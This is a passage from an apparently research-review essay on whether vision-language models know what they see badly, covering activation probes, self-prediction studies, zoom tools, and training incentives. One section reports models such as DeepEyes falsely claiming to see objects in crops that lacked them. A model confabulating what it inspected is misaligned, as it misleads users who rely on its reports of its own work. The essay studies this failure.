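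Another of Genpei Zhang's experiments fits this explanation. Adding a middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's final one corrected 122 of the 142 errors in which the model had said no after a middle layer favoured yes, but none of the 51 in which it had said yes. A general push towards yes would produce this pattern. Some of the paper's counts for the other two models fit less well, so a constant lean towards yes probably isn't the full explanation. On MMVP, which tests finer visual details, the right answer appeared in only 29.5% of LLaVA's errors.

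### What changing the activations adds

As with steering on TRAPSBench, changing the activations can show whether a model uses what a probe reads. Zhaoning Zhang removed the part of the activations that the shape-matching probe relied on, or amplified it by a factor of two or four. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, no more than with random edits. The model therefore does not use what the probe reads to produce its answer.

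The same edits made no difference when Qwen3-VL-8B matched points between real photographs of a scene, although it got 77% of the matches right. It must have used the information through other activations. When an edit of this kind has no effect, the model doesn't depend on that copy of the information, but it may still use another.

Genpei Zhang's version of the test is less informative. It replaced activations from a question the model got wrong with activations from one it got right, and counted how often the wrong answer became right. That happened in none of 50 attempts with LLaVA, none of 44 with Qwen, and at most one of 50 with InternVL3 at any one layer and position. The paper concludes that the readable answer doesn't influence the output. But the two questions always had opposite correct answers, so if the model wrongly said no, the replacement came from a question to which no was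 correct. Even activations that fully controlled the answer would have left it at no, so the result is weak evidence either way.

A successful intervention is better evidence that the detail is present but unused, provided that random changes don't have the same effect. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that strengthening the direction that represents the count made models count more accurately, while random directions made them less accurate. This directly supports the view that models don't use all the information they have when counting, one of the documented blind spots. It also fits the AllSpark Team's finding that a classifier could recover counts the language model got wrong.

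Zhaoning Zhang also located a few dozen attention heads that compare the two images. Each head controls which tokens draw information from which others. Preventing 32 of them from drawing on the first image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the squiggles by 15.2 points, to about the 25% expected from guessing. The models did poorly on a harder task, matching the same part of two different animals or vehicles. Training only the parameters that determine what these heads attend to, 0.02% of the model's total, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. The training left the encoder unchanged, so the visual tokens must already have contained much of what the model needed.

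That still doesn't mean the untrained model could have expressed doubt. On the animals and vehicles, a probe at the answer position did no better than the model itself, so the evidence was in the visual tokens but had not reached the answer position, where it could conflict with the answer. On the squiggles, the evidence had reached that position. A model might learn to use such a signal to hedge, but one that could use it well would often be able to give the right answer instead.

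## Can a model tell in advance what it will see badly?

Some decisions must be made before a model's confidence in any single answer is available. Someone who wants a model to process ten thousand scanned receipts needs to know beforehand whether it reads receipts well. If the model could predict this accurately, it could pass the work to a better system or request sharper scans.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether 27 open and six proprietary models could predict their own accuracy on visual tasks. They grouped 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, including counting, reading text, judging relative depth and solving math problems with figures. Before a model answered any of the questions, they defined one kind of task in a sentence, showed the model two example questions with their images, and asked what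 percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. They averaged the replies to three wordings of the prompt and scored the predictions on the 11 kinds of task that ranked the models reliably. One open model often didn't follow the required format, so the main results cover 26 of the 27 open models.

On average, the open models predicted 84% and achieved 72%, and 23 of the 26 predicted too high. The average overestimate would be larger without three Mistral models, which predicted 0% for many kinds. These models often answered that they could not process images, although the prompt included two. Some of the strongest proprietary models predicted too low. Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted 12 points less than it achieved, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 points less.

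A model can predict its overall score accurately and still misjudge how it will do on specific tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall score of 86% and got 87%, but it predicted that its worst task would be finding small details in large photographs, where it got 94%.

### Picking the harder of two kinds

Kim and Moon therefore checked whether the predictions put the seven kinds of task in the right order. They compared the kinds in all 21 possible pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions were right about which kind was harder in 52% of cases, about the same as chance. Ranking the kinds by the other open models' average accuracy was right in 94%, because what is hard for one model is mostly hard for all of them.

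The 52% is at the low end of the method's results. With other example questions in the prompt, the figure rose to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model to beat the other models' average, with 85% against 70%. When Kim and Moon asked it directly which of two kinds it would do better on, it was right only 49% of the time.

The open models got only 42% of these direct choices right. They strongly tended to name whichever kind came first in the prompt, but the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so that tendency alone would produce ties. In each of the ten pairs with the largest gaps, more models chose the kind they were worse at than the better one, so their choices must also reflect some inaccurate estimate of their own abilities.

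One such idea shows up in the open models' predictions, which were 7 points higher on tasks that call for reasoning, such as visual math and college-level questions, than on tasks that mostly call for perception, such as counting and reading text. Their accuracy was actually 10 points higher on the perceptual tasks. The Mistral models' zeros may account for part of this mismatch. Another possible reason is that models learn about AI from text written before they existed, much of which describes older models with poor perception.

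Models also predicted their own difficulties slightly better when the question wasn't about them. When Kim and Moon asked how "a typical vision-language model" would do, the answers matched the kind that was harder for the answering model in 59% of cases, compared with 52% when they asked the model about itself. So the models have some general knowledge of what is hard, but they don't fully apply it to themselves.

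### Crowds and blur

The researchers also asked how accuracy would change as images got worse or more crowded. Each prompt showed three example questions at one level of difficulty. For counting, the levels ran from 1–3 objects to 21–50.

All 27 open models underestimated how much their counting accuracy would fall as the number of objects increased, and 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21–50 objects as for 1–3. With blurred or partly covered images, most models predicted too large a drop, often to zero. Some of that error is understandable, because a model that can't see anything in a blurred image still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A prediction of zero could be a fair estimate of how many images it could read.

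Even so, the contrast between crowds and blur fits a pattern from the tests of unanswerable questions, in which models did best when the obstacle was easy to see. Blur is visible in the image, but a sharp photograph of forty apples shows no sign of a problem, so a model could anticipate difficulty there only if it had some information about how it counts.

The proprietary models predicted these drops much better. On blur, compression, covering and noise, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points less accurate than a forecast based on the other models' average drop, compared with 15 points for the typical open model. Sonnet 5.5 also predicted its own drop in counting much better than that forecast did. Its counting stays far more accurate than other models' as the number of objects grows, so the average overestimates its drop.

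### Shared difficulty and self-knowledge

If a model correctly predicts that it will do badly on visual math, the prediction may reflect something specific to that model, or only that visual math is hard for every model. Kim and Moon call the latter shared difficulty. It accounts for 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy across the 11 kinds. Another 36% comes from some models being better overall, and the remaining 20% from strengths and weaknesses particular to each model.

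The invented example below shows how the researchers separate these. It gives one model's accuracy on four kinds of task and two sets of predictions the model might make.

| Kind of task | Other models' average | This model | Particular to this model | Prediction based on shared difficulty | Prediction based on self-knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 80% | 83% | +3 | 90% | 83% |
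| Counting | 70% | 61% | −9 | 80% | 71% |
| Relative depth | 60% | 69% | +9 | 70% | 89% |
| Visual math | 50% | 47% | −3 | 60% | 77% |

The predictions based on shared difficulty are the other models' average plus ten points. They are right about which kind is harder in five of the six pairs, but they contain no information about this model, so they don't reflect that it is unusually bad at counting and unusually good at depth. The predictions in the last column reflect both, but they are right in only four pairs because they don't account for math being hard for all the models.

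To measure self-knowledge, Kim and Moon fit two straight lines across the kinds of task:

yₐ = α + βRₐ + eₐ

pₐ = α′ + β′Rₐ + dₐ

Here a is the kind of task, y is the model's accuracy, p is its prediction, and R is the other models' average accuracy. The leftovers e show where the model does better or worse than that average suggests, and the leftovers d show where it predicts it will do so. The correlation between d and e, called a partial correlation, is 0 in the example for predictions based on shared difficulty and 1 for those based on self-knowledge. If the model overestimates its accuracy by the same amount on every kind of task, the correlation doesn't change.

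The open models' partial correlation averaged +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a control, the researchers replaced each model's predictions with those other models had made about themselves, which gave −0.01. The difference is slightly too small to rule out chance. When the prompt used different example questions, the partial correlation fell to between 0.02 and 0.05, so the models' predictions show very little sign of self-knowledge.

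Studies of text models have drawn the same distinction for single questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides what a model's activations reveal about its correctness into public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information, such as whether the model recalled a fact. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. If a model could judge its own abilities, it should have done better than another model on questions where it said yes and the other said no. After the researchers allowed for some models being more accurate overall, the models that said yes did hardly any better. A Claude model's assessment of itself matched a Gemini model's performance about as well as its own.

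Math was only an apparent exception, because the reasoning models had tried to solve the problems when asked whether they could. That is a good way to find out, but it isn't a prediction made in advance.

### Learning from past results

Kim and Moon tested whether models could better predict their own accuracy when the prompt included a record of their earlier answers. With 15 marked answers for a kind of task, the average error in the open models' predictions fell from 22 points to 12. Simply using the share of right answers in the record as the prediction would have given an error of about 9 points.

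Without the marks, the same 15 answers reduced the error only to 19 points. The models were barely able to identify their wrong answers from the answers alone. When the researchers told a model that another model's record was its own, its predictions moved more than halfway towards that record.

The researchers then trained three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. They also trained copies of each model to predict a different model's accuracy.

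| Model | Average overestimate, untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another model's | Harder kind picked, untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.6 points | 2.3 | −7.5 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.8 points | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 14.8 points | 0.2 | 7.6 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

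Training the models on their own results almost eliminated their overestimates. But they still couldn't predict which of two new kinds would be harder for them, and two of the three predicted this better after training on another model's results than on their own. Using the other models' average identified the harder kind in 94% to 96% of the same pairs.

Even getting the overall level right does not show much insight. Qwen3.5-9B had the same average error, 2.3 points, when it trained on Gemma-4-31B's results as when it trained on its own, so it had apparently just learned roughly what number to give.

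Each training run covered only 21 to 25 kinds of task, which is very few for teaching a model to recognize its own weaknesses in general. Kim and Moon also used only one training method and note that others might work better.

### What five attempts reveal

Once a model starts answering, the probabilities it gives its answers provide some information about its own weaknesses. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it gave to its answers. Across kinds of task, this average had a partial correlation of +0.26 with the model's accuracy, and the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. It rose to +0.36 when they used all the questions instead of five of each kind. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had a partial correlation of −0.01 with the model's accuracy, so the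 signal doesn't come from the questions.

For GPT-6 Luna, the partial correlation was +0.46 with five questions per kind and +0.78 with all the questions. It had been −0.03 with the model's stated predictions.

The models didn't put this information into words. When Kim and Moon asked right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, the replies reached only +0.13, about the same as the predictions made before answering. They also turned on reasoning for two models, which made both less overconfident but didn't clearly fix their predictions. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, one model was right 41% of the time and the other 51%.

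Five trial questions are a small test, so this is not really foresight. The researchers looked for earlier traces of foresight by probing three models' activations just before each model stated its prediction. For kinds of task, they found nothing specific to the model. For image conditions, the probe predicted one model's accuracy, but probes on the other two models' activations predicted it nearly as well. With so few kinds to train on, the probes could easily have missed something.

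### The developers' lists

A model could also learn its weaknesses from the lists that developers publish, which are more specific than most of the predictions in the study. Anthropic warns about counting, especially large numbers of small objects, and about images that are rotated, low-quality or under 200 pixels. OpenAI also lists non-Latin scripts, graphs that distinguish lines by solid, dashed or dotted strokes, and panoramic and fisheye photographs. Anyone who had read Anthropic's warning about counting would have predicted the effect of 21–50 objects better than 22 of the 27 open models did.

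The lists have no numbers, though, so a user can't learn from them whether a model will miscount one photograph in fifty or one in two. They also don't rank the weaknesses. In June 2026, Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* reported that the model passed 3 of 10 counting tasks and 15 of 19 spatial ones. The samples are small, but they suggest the warning about counting still matters more than the one about location.

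Lists also go out of date. Anthropic's guide for the 2024 Claude 3 models gave two examples of tasks Claude might struggle with: reading an analog clock and describing the exact positions of chess pieces. The version online in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was current, gave the same two examples in the same words. The current version mentions neither and says only that coordinates and locations are approximate.

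The old warning about clocks stayed true until at least March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 still did badly on ClockBench. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to read plain dials well, so dropping the example is reasonable. But its removal isn't evidence that the newest models can read a clock with Roman numerals or a mirrored face. Anthropic may have rewritten the item for another reason, such as Claude's new ability to return the coordinates of objects (see Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*).

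If a model trained on the 2025 guide says that it has trouble with analog clocks, there is some case for counting this as self-knowledge. Colour-blind people often learn that they are colour-blind from a test, and they know it even though they can't see the colours they are missing. A model that repeats a correct warning also gives the user something to act on.

The colour-blind person was tested themselves, whereas the text a model learns from mostly describes earlier models, because its own results don't exist yet. A developer can add those results later, in further training or in standing instructions, but then the model depends on the developer to keep them current. If someone fine-tuned the model until it read clocks perfectly, it might well go on warning that it reads them badly. A good test of whether a stated limit reflects the model's abilities would be to change the ability, leave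 the text about it unchanged, and ask the model again.

GPT-6.1 Terra's self-description may be outdated. The model predicted that it would do worst at finding small details, which resembles OpenAI's warning about small text, but this was one of its best kinds of task. Kim and Moon's experiment with swapped records also suggests that models would accept a list written for another model.

### What knowing a limit requires

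Knowing the limits of one's perception could require three separate things. First, the model must have an internal signal that tracks how well it sees. Second, it must use this signal to decide what to do, for example to decline, ask for a sharper image or pass the question on. Third, it must report the limit truthfully, and the report must come from the signal rather than from similar sentences in its training data.

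An animal can have a confidence signal and act on it without being able to report it in words. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more likely to have made the right choice. When a model recites a developer's list of limitations, by contrast, its report may be correct but isn't based on any such signal.

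There is fairly good evidence that the probability a model gives its answers indicates what it sees badly. Over a few attempts, this probability tracks the model's particular weaknesses, and on single answers it is often a better guide than the confidence the model states. But the signal is weak for some kinds of question, and nobody has found a reliable one that is available before the model starts answering.

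There is much less evidence that such predictions are useful. Kim and Moon calculated what would happen if models handed their worst kinds of task to a stronger system. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means handing questions off at random and 1 means handing them off in the ideal order. Before training, the open models' predictions scored 0.02. Training three models on their own results raised their average from 0.10 to 0.59. Answer probability from five questions per kind scored only 0.11 across the open models, although it contains information about the model that the predictions lack. It apparently doesn't track how hard each kind of task is for models in general, which matters more for this decision, well enough. Using the other models' average as the predictor scored 0.84.

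The results were similar when the task was to save money by choosing a smaller image. Compared with the best choice, relying on the open models' predictions lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, while relying on other models' results lowered it by 1.0. In both cases the researchers made the decision from the model's numbers. A model that had to choose for itself might do better or worse.

The models fall short most clearly in reporting their weaknesses truthfully. Their statements barely matched each model's particular weaknesses, whether the researchers asked before or after an answer. Warnings based on what is hard for models in general would still be enough for many practical purposes, since a user with a pile of receipts only needs the warning to be good. But most of the open models did badly by that easier standard too.

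### People misjudge their own sight

One could object that this standard is unfair, because people also predict their own perceptual failures badly. The best-known examples involve change blindness, the failure to notice a change during a brief interruption of the view. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment in which a stranger started a conversation with a pedestrian, workmen carried a door between them, and a different person took the stranger's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the change.

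Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, compared such failures with people's predictions. They asked 102 students to search a photograph of a room or a table for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. When a student finished searching, the screen went white for a fifth of a second and the photograph came back with one object replaced by another. Only 38% of the students could identify the change. The researchers showed other students the same sort of changes, marked with arrows, and 83% predicted that they would have noticed most of the changes without being warned.

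People also underestimated the effect of clutter, as the models did. The share who noticed the change fell from 65% with four objects in the picture to 9% with ten, while predictions fell only about half as steeply. Other studies have found similar overconfidence. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* cites a study in which 88% of people predicted they would notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a film, although only 42% of viewers had noticed it.

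People also seem to rely on shared difficulty. In *Metacognitive judgements of change detection predict change blindness*, by Barnas and Ward (2021), participants looked for changes between alternating pictures. Six or seven months later, they saw the same pairs and rated how likely they would be to spot each change. They had been faster to find the changes they later rated as easy. But ratings from a new group predicted the original participants' search times just as well as their own ratings did. By Kim and Moon's stricter standard, the original participants showed no self-knowledge either.

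Experience helps people less than one might hope. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021) showed 80 students a card trick in which the magician secretly swaps the cards. Students who missed the swap later estimated that about 3 in 10 other people would notice it, while those who saw it estimated almost 6 in 10. But when the researchers described a different version of the swap, having missed the first one made no reliable difference to the estimates. Similarly, the trained models learned from their results but did not learn which new tasks would be hard. People get even less of this experience in daily life, because nobody points out the changes they miss.

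The objection is right that people can't fully foresee their visual failures either, but their mistakes are narrower than the models'. When Beck and colleagues told students to look for changes, the students found 78% of them, and others who imagined doing this predicted 71%. People were overconfident only when the change was unexpected. Kim and Moon told the models exactly what the task would be, so their test was closer to the condition where people predicted well.

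People can also judge their performance fairly well while they are working. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, observers caught about 75% of changes on a display, and their confidence generally matched their accuracy. The participants in Barnas and Ward's study could at least tell harder changes from easier ones, while the open models could barely tell harder kinds of task from easier ones. The comparison is indirect, because Kim and Moon did not ask people to predict their accuracy on the same 13 kinds of task.

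## Does looking again or reasoning longer help?

A model that can't predict its weak spots may still overcome one while working on an answer. It can crop the picture and enlarge the relevant part, measure positions with code, call an object detector or text reader, describe the picture before answering, or reason for longer. A developer can add any of these methods without retraining the model, although some models have been trained to use them.

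Cropping is the most direct remedy for small details. If a newer Claude model crops the kitchen clock from the original file and enlarges it fourfold, the clock spans about 43 patches instead of seven, and one minute moves the tip of the minute hand by almost two patches. If the tool has access only to the service's shrunken copy, cropping can't recover the lost pixels, but it still spreads the remaining ones over more visual tokens.

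Code can measure the angle of a clock hand very precisely, but the model must first identify which pixels belong to which hand, and models often get this wrong. Traditional text-recognition programs are useful because they depend less on the language prior, though they can make more errors overall.

### Counting a crowd in tiles

*RECOUNT* (2026) and *LGCount* (2026), which describe specialised counting systems, both attribute the difficulty of counting crowded objects to several objects sharing one patch or token. Suppose a photograph shows 40 apples packed in a crate. If the model cuts the photograph into four tiles and enlarges each to the original's size before encoding it, every apple gets four times as many tokens.

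The model then counts the apples in each tile and adds up the results, which can introduce a new error. Say six apples lie across a cut, each shared by two tiles. Counting every partly visible apple gives 46, and counting only whole apples gives 34. Jia and colleagues told models to count only objects whose centre lies inside the tile. This gives the correct total of 40, provided the model can locate the centre of a half-hidden apple. They also warned the models that tiles often contain none of the objects. Without this warning, a model might report apples in an empty tile.

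Enlarging an image can also add errors. *LGCount* runs its tiles through a generative upscaler, a network that fills in plausible detail. This may separate two blurred apples, but the added detail is a guess and could make a patch of straw look like an apple.

Tiling a sparse picture risks these errors for little benefit, so the system has to decide when to tile. Two methods do this without relying on the counter to detect its own mistakes. *LGCount* points out that the counter's single look is too unreliable to base the decision on, so it uses a rough count from another component, then reports the median of three counts. *RECOUNT* crops wherever several candidate objects fall into one patch.

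### Scores with and without zooming

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with and without a tool for cropping and enlarging images. The table shows results for four of them on three tests of fine detail.

| Model | V*Bench, without → with | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% → 83.3% | 72.6% → 72.0% | 42.9% → 42.9% |
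| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% → 84.8% | 64.0% → 68.2% | 29.7% → 37.3% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% → 87.8% | 67.4% → 73.2% | 33.7% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% → 91.1% | 75.7% → 79.5% | 36.9% → 48.6% |

Zooming helped three of these models, most on VisualProbe, where they had the most room to improve. But on a fourth test, MME-RealWorld-Lite, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 54.7% to 51.0%.

A solid average gain can come from few questions. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *R²* that tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over seven tests from 57.2% to 63.3%, but at most 12.44% of the questions on any one test clearly benefited. On V*Bench and HR-Bench, the model reliably solved more than 60% of the questions with or without tools, and it did worse with tools on some questions.

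The size of the gain also depends on how researchers run the comparison. Without tools, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% on V*Bench in one study and 74.9% in the other. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that describing a zoom tool in the prompt but forbidding its use lowered the scores of two Qwen models by 5.8 and 13.0 points. When the models were allowed to use the tool, Qwen3-VL-8B, which had been trained with such a tool, improved from 53.0% to 61.2% across six tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no such training, fell from 48.4% to 42.2%.

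### Misreading the enlarged picture

A model can zoom in and still misreport what the crop contains. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on V*Bench by replacing a model's first crop with either one centred on the object in question or one that didn't contain it. They then checked whether the model's next statement was true.

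DeepEyes claimed to see the object in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it, and PixelReasoner in 56.9%. CodeV rarely made that mistake, but it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. DeepEyes's claim to have seen the object is therefore almost worthless as evidence, because the model makes it whatever the crop shows. False claims of seeing the object are confabulations even when the final answer is right. In one example, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner correctly answered "Mickey Mouse" after claiming to see the target in a random crop and in a black one.

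This is not true of every model that zooms. The researchers' own model, trained on questions where a closer view helps, was right about 94.5% of the crops. Wang and colleagues replaced all of each model's crops with random parts of the same picture. DeepEyes' accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 91.1% to 30.4% on V*Bench, so Qwen's answers evidently depended on the crops. Part of that fall came from runs that ended without an answer. Qwen could detect a wrong crop, at least when the mismatch was this obvious, and it often requested replacements until it reached its limit.

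### VIALS-AA

Scientific images are a harder test because a model has to find the evidence and also know how to interpret it. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as protein gels, cell counts and plasmid maps. Without tools, the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%, and they got under 17% of the questions right in all three attempts. Between 83% and 93% of each model's errors came from misreading the image rather than from mistakes in calculation or scientific principle, and the most common were miscounting and mismeasuring.

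Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave newer models the same questions and let them run code and inspect the images. Gemini 4 Carbon got 64% of the questions right in all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra got 63%. These scores are much higher than the earlier ones, but the models changed along with the tools, so it is unclear from the scores how much the tools contributed.

Models that inspected images more did not reliably answer more questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, though Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. On Scale AI's own benchmark in 2025, o3 made 16,116 tool calls and scored lower than GPT-5, which made 10,212. The extra calls may still have helped, because a model with weaker vision may need more of them to reach the same score. A fairer test would compare one model's scores at increasing limits on tool calls.

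One VIALS-AA question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel, which a viewer finds by comparing the spot's height with a scale. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly after enlarging the picture fourfold and looking at the result. The file was only 412 pixels wide, so enlarging it added no information, but it made the picture about 51 patches wide instead of 13. Sonnet also answered correctly, by measuring the scale in pixels and calculating a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons.

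Grok 4.7 looked at 20 images over 27 turns, drawing grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70. It had apparently measured the position of the printed number "22" and its arrow instead of the spot they pointed to. Sonnet measured the number at about 53 on the scale. Grok's further checks couldn't correct the error because they were also aimed at the wrong thing.

Repeating the whole task may be a better check than inspecting for longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi got only 45% right in all three runs. Its answers to roughly 30% of the questions were therefore right in some runs and wrong in others, and comparing the runs would have exposed the disagreement. Comparing runs would not expose errors that a model repeats each time.

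### Does the model know when to look again?

A zoom tool helps a model most when the model uses it on questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) has the model declare at the start whether it will zoom, and instructs it not to if the relevant object is "already clear enough". That judgement may be unreliable, because a model that misreads a clock may also rate the clock as clear.

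Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a zoom tool, rewarding only right answers. On three tests, they looked at the questions that the model got wrong without the tool both before and after training. It still got 370 of these wrong with the tool available, and it hadn't zoomed in 271 of those cases. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have used the tool in 82 of them. If that sample is typical, the model failed to zoom when it should have in about 60% of the 370 cases.

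Zooming wouldn't have fixed all of these failures. In the 99 cases where the model zoomed and still failed, it cropped the wrong area 52 times and misread a crop that contained the answer 37 times. In the other ten, the detail was still hard to make out. The 370 cases also leave out the model's successes. Across all six tests, zooming corrected 82 answers, though in 30 of those the reviewers did not agree that the crop explained the correction.

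Qwen3-VL-8B makes the opposite mistake and zooms too often. In Wang and colleagues' test, it zoomed on about 95% of V*Bench questions, although it could answer 84% correctly without the tool. In 64% of its calls, the right answer's probability was already more than 95 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative. Zooming on nearly every question is no evidence that the model can identify which answers need checking, though checking even a high-probability answer can be sensible, because the model has no answer key and the answer can be wrong. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) found that models zoomed even when the whole picture was relevant, and it calls this kind of zooming a learned reflex.

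Wang and colleagues trace Qwen's gain on V*Bench to about a fifth of its runs, in which a crop made the right answer more likely and the model stopped in time. These runs account for the gain partly by definition, but their small share is still notable.

None of these results comes from the leading commercial models, whose makers don't expose the probabilities that some of these tests need. The evidence is that the open models zoom mostly out of habit, too rarely in one case and too often in another.

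### A budget for further looks

A system can also decide when to look again by a fixed rule. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, score how strongly an image supports a claim such as "there is a dog in the image":

s = ℓ(image) − ℓ(black image)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives the words of the claim. If ℓ is −0.9 with the photograph and −2.5 with a black image, the score is 1.6. If the model mentions a dog only because such scenes usually have one, replacing the photograph with a black image barely changes ℓ, and the score is near zero. The system asserts claims whose score reaches a threshold and abstains on the rest.

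LLaVA-1.5 had to withhold most claims to keep its error rate low. On 1,440 claims about objects, half of them false, it could assert only 18% if at most 5% of its assertions could be false, and 40% if the limit was 20%. The threshold was chosen on the same claims used to measure these figures, so the error limits may not hold for new claims.

Xu and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of labelled claims so that the limit holds for new claims of the same kind with at least 90% probability. A threshold can meet the limit on the labelled claims by luck, and this becomes more likely as they try more thresholds. With 17 candidates and a 5% limit, even a threshold that accepts no false claims must accept at least 101 claims to pass, because 0.95¹⁰¹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.1/17.

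Further looks can recover some of the lost claims. If a score falls in a borderline range, the system examines five overlapping crops and keeps the best result:

s′ = max(ℓ(image), ℓ(crop 1), …, ℓ(crop 5)) − ℓ(black image)

A small dog may show up clearly in one crop of an image, so taking the highest score across crops can help detect it. But this can only raise scores, for false claims as well as true ones. When the researchers looked again at every claim and kept the old threshold, the share of false assertions exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of their data. The threshold therefore has to be set using the scores after the extra looks. In one example, it rose from 0.16 to 0.49.

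| Limit on false assertions | Claims asserted, no further looks | Claims asserted, looks at borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

At the two looser limits, looking again clearly helps, and it takes about two extra runs of the model per claim. At the 5% limit, the system asserts less than before because it also has to choose among seven borderline ranges. That makes 119 combinations, and even a combination with no errors now needs 139 accepted claims to pass. Under an equally strict correction, the version without further looks asserts only 4%.

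The method also worked on objects mentioned in LLaVA's own captions. Of these objects, 20.6% were not in the picture. With a 10% limit, looking again raised the share of objects that could be asserted from 24% to 34%. With a 5% limit, none could be asserted, with or without looking again.

Like the comparison with a missing image, the score measures whether a claim depends on the picture, not whether the model has read the picture correctly. Its AUROC was only 0.57 for claims that one object is left or right of another, because a black image removes the support for true and false claims alike. Comparing the photograph with its mirror image raised the AUROC to 0.77, because mirroring makes a true claim false. Turning pictures upside down did not work for "above" and "below", apparently because upside-down scenes are too unusual for the model.

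### Reasoning for longer

Longer reasoning adds no new pixels, so it can't recover a detail that the visual tokens lack. It can help when the tokens contain the detail but the model hasn't used it. For example, the model can check a clock reading against the position of the hour hand.

An early version of this idea was to have the model describe the picture first. Singh, Gupta and Garg (2025), in *Are VLMs Really Blind*, tried this on simple geometric tasks, mostly from BlindTest. A model wrote a caption guided by keywords from the question, and Gemini Flash answered from the caption alone. Average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 58.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 27.6% to 40.8% for PaliGemma. But in both cases a different model now gave the answer, which may explain much of the gain. When Gemini Flash wrote the captions as well as the answers, it improved only from 39.6% to 44.0%. Counting did not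 improve consistently. If a caption leaves out a ring or adds one, the model that answers cannot correct the error because it never sees the picture.

Some of the benefit credited to zooming may come from reasoning. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) points to an experiment with DeepEyes in which training on text-only reasoning, with no extra views of the picture, already brought strong gains. Wang and colleagues' measurements of DeepEyes fit this. After a zoom, its lead for the right answer grew by 0.41 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it grew by 0.36 even when the crop came from an irrelevant part of the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's lead grew by 0.20 after a zoom but by 0.00 with an irrelevant crop, so its gain came from what the crops showed.

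Reasoning can also build on a false reading, since every sentence a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If a model wrongly writes that the hour hand points at the 10, it can do the remaining arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong time. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained for accuracy often gave its answer before using its tools. Wang and colleagues found that the model had already settled on its final answer in the text before its first zoom in about 58% of runs where the crops contributed nothing, compared with 28% of runs where they helped.

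Whether reasoning helps on balance seems to depend on the model, as the mixed results on TRAPSBench suggest.

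## Why do models answer anyway, and can training change that?

A vision-language model can detect that an image is black and still describe a scene in it, so poor perception can't be the only reason models answer when they shouldn't. Researchers have blamed their training examples, the way tests score their answers, and the feedback that shapes their replies. Each explanation suggests a change, and researchers have tried several.

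### Training images almost always match their questions

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) starts from the loss, the number training is designed to reduce. For each training example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a model that gives it 100% has a loss of zero.

Suppose a training set asks the same yes-or-no question about many photographs. The answer is yes for 90% of them, and the photograph always settles it. A model that reads every photograph perfectly has an average loss of zero. A model that ignores the photographs can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 90% every time, which costs it

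−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If the answer is yes for 99% of the photographs, ignoring them costs only 0.06. If the answers are evenly split, it costs 0.69. So the easier an answer is to predict from the question, the less training rewards looking at the picture. The first proposition in the paper states this in general:

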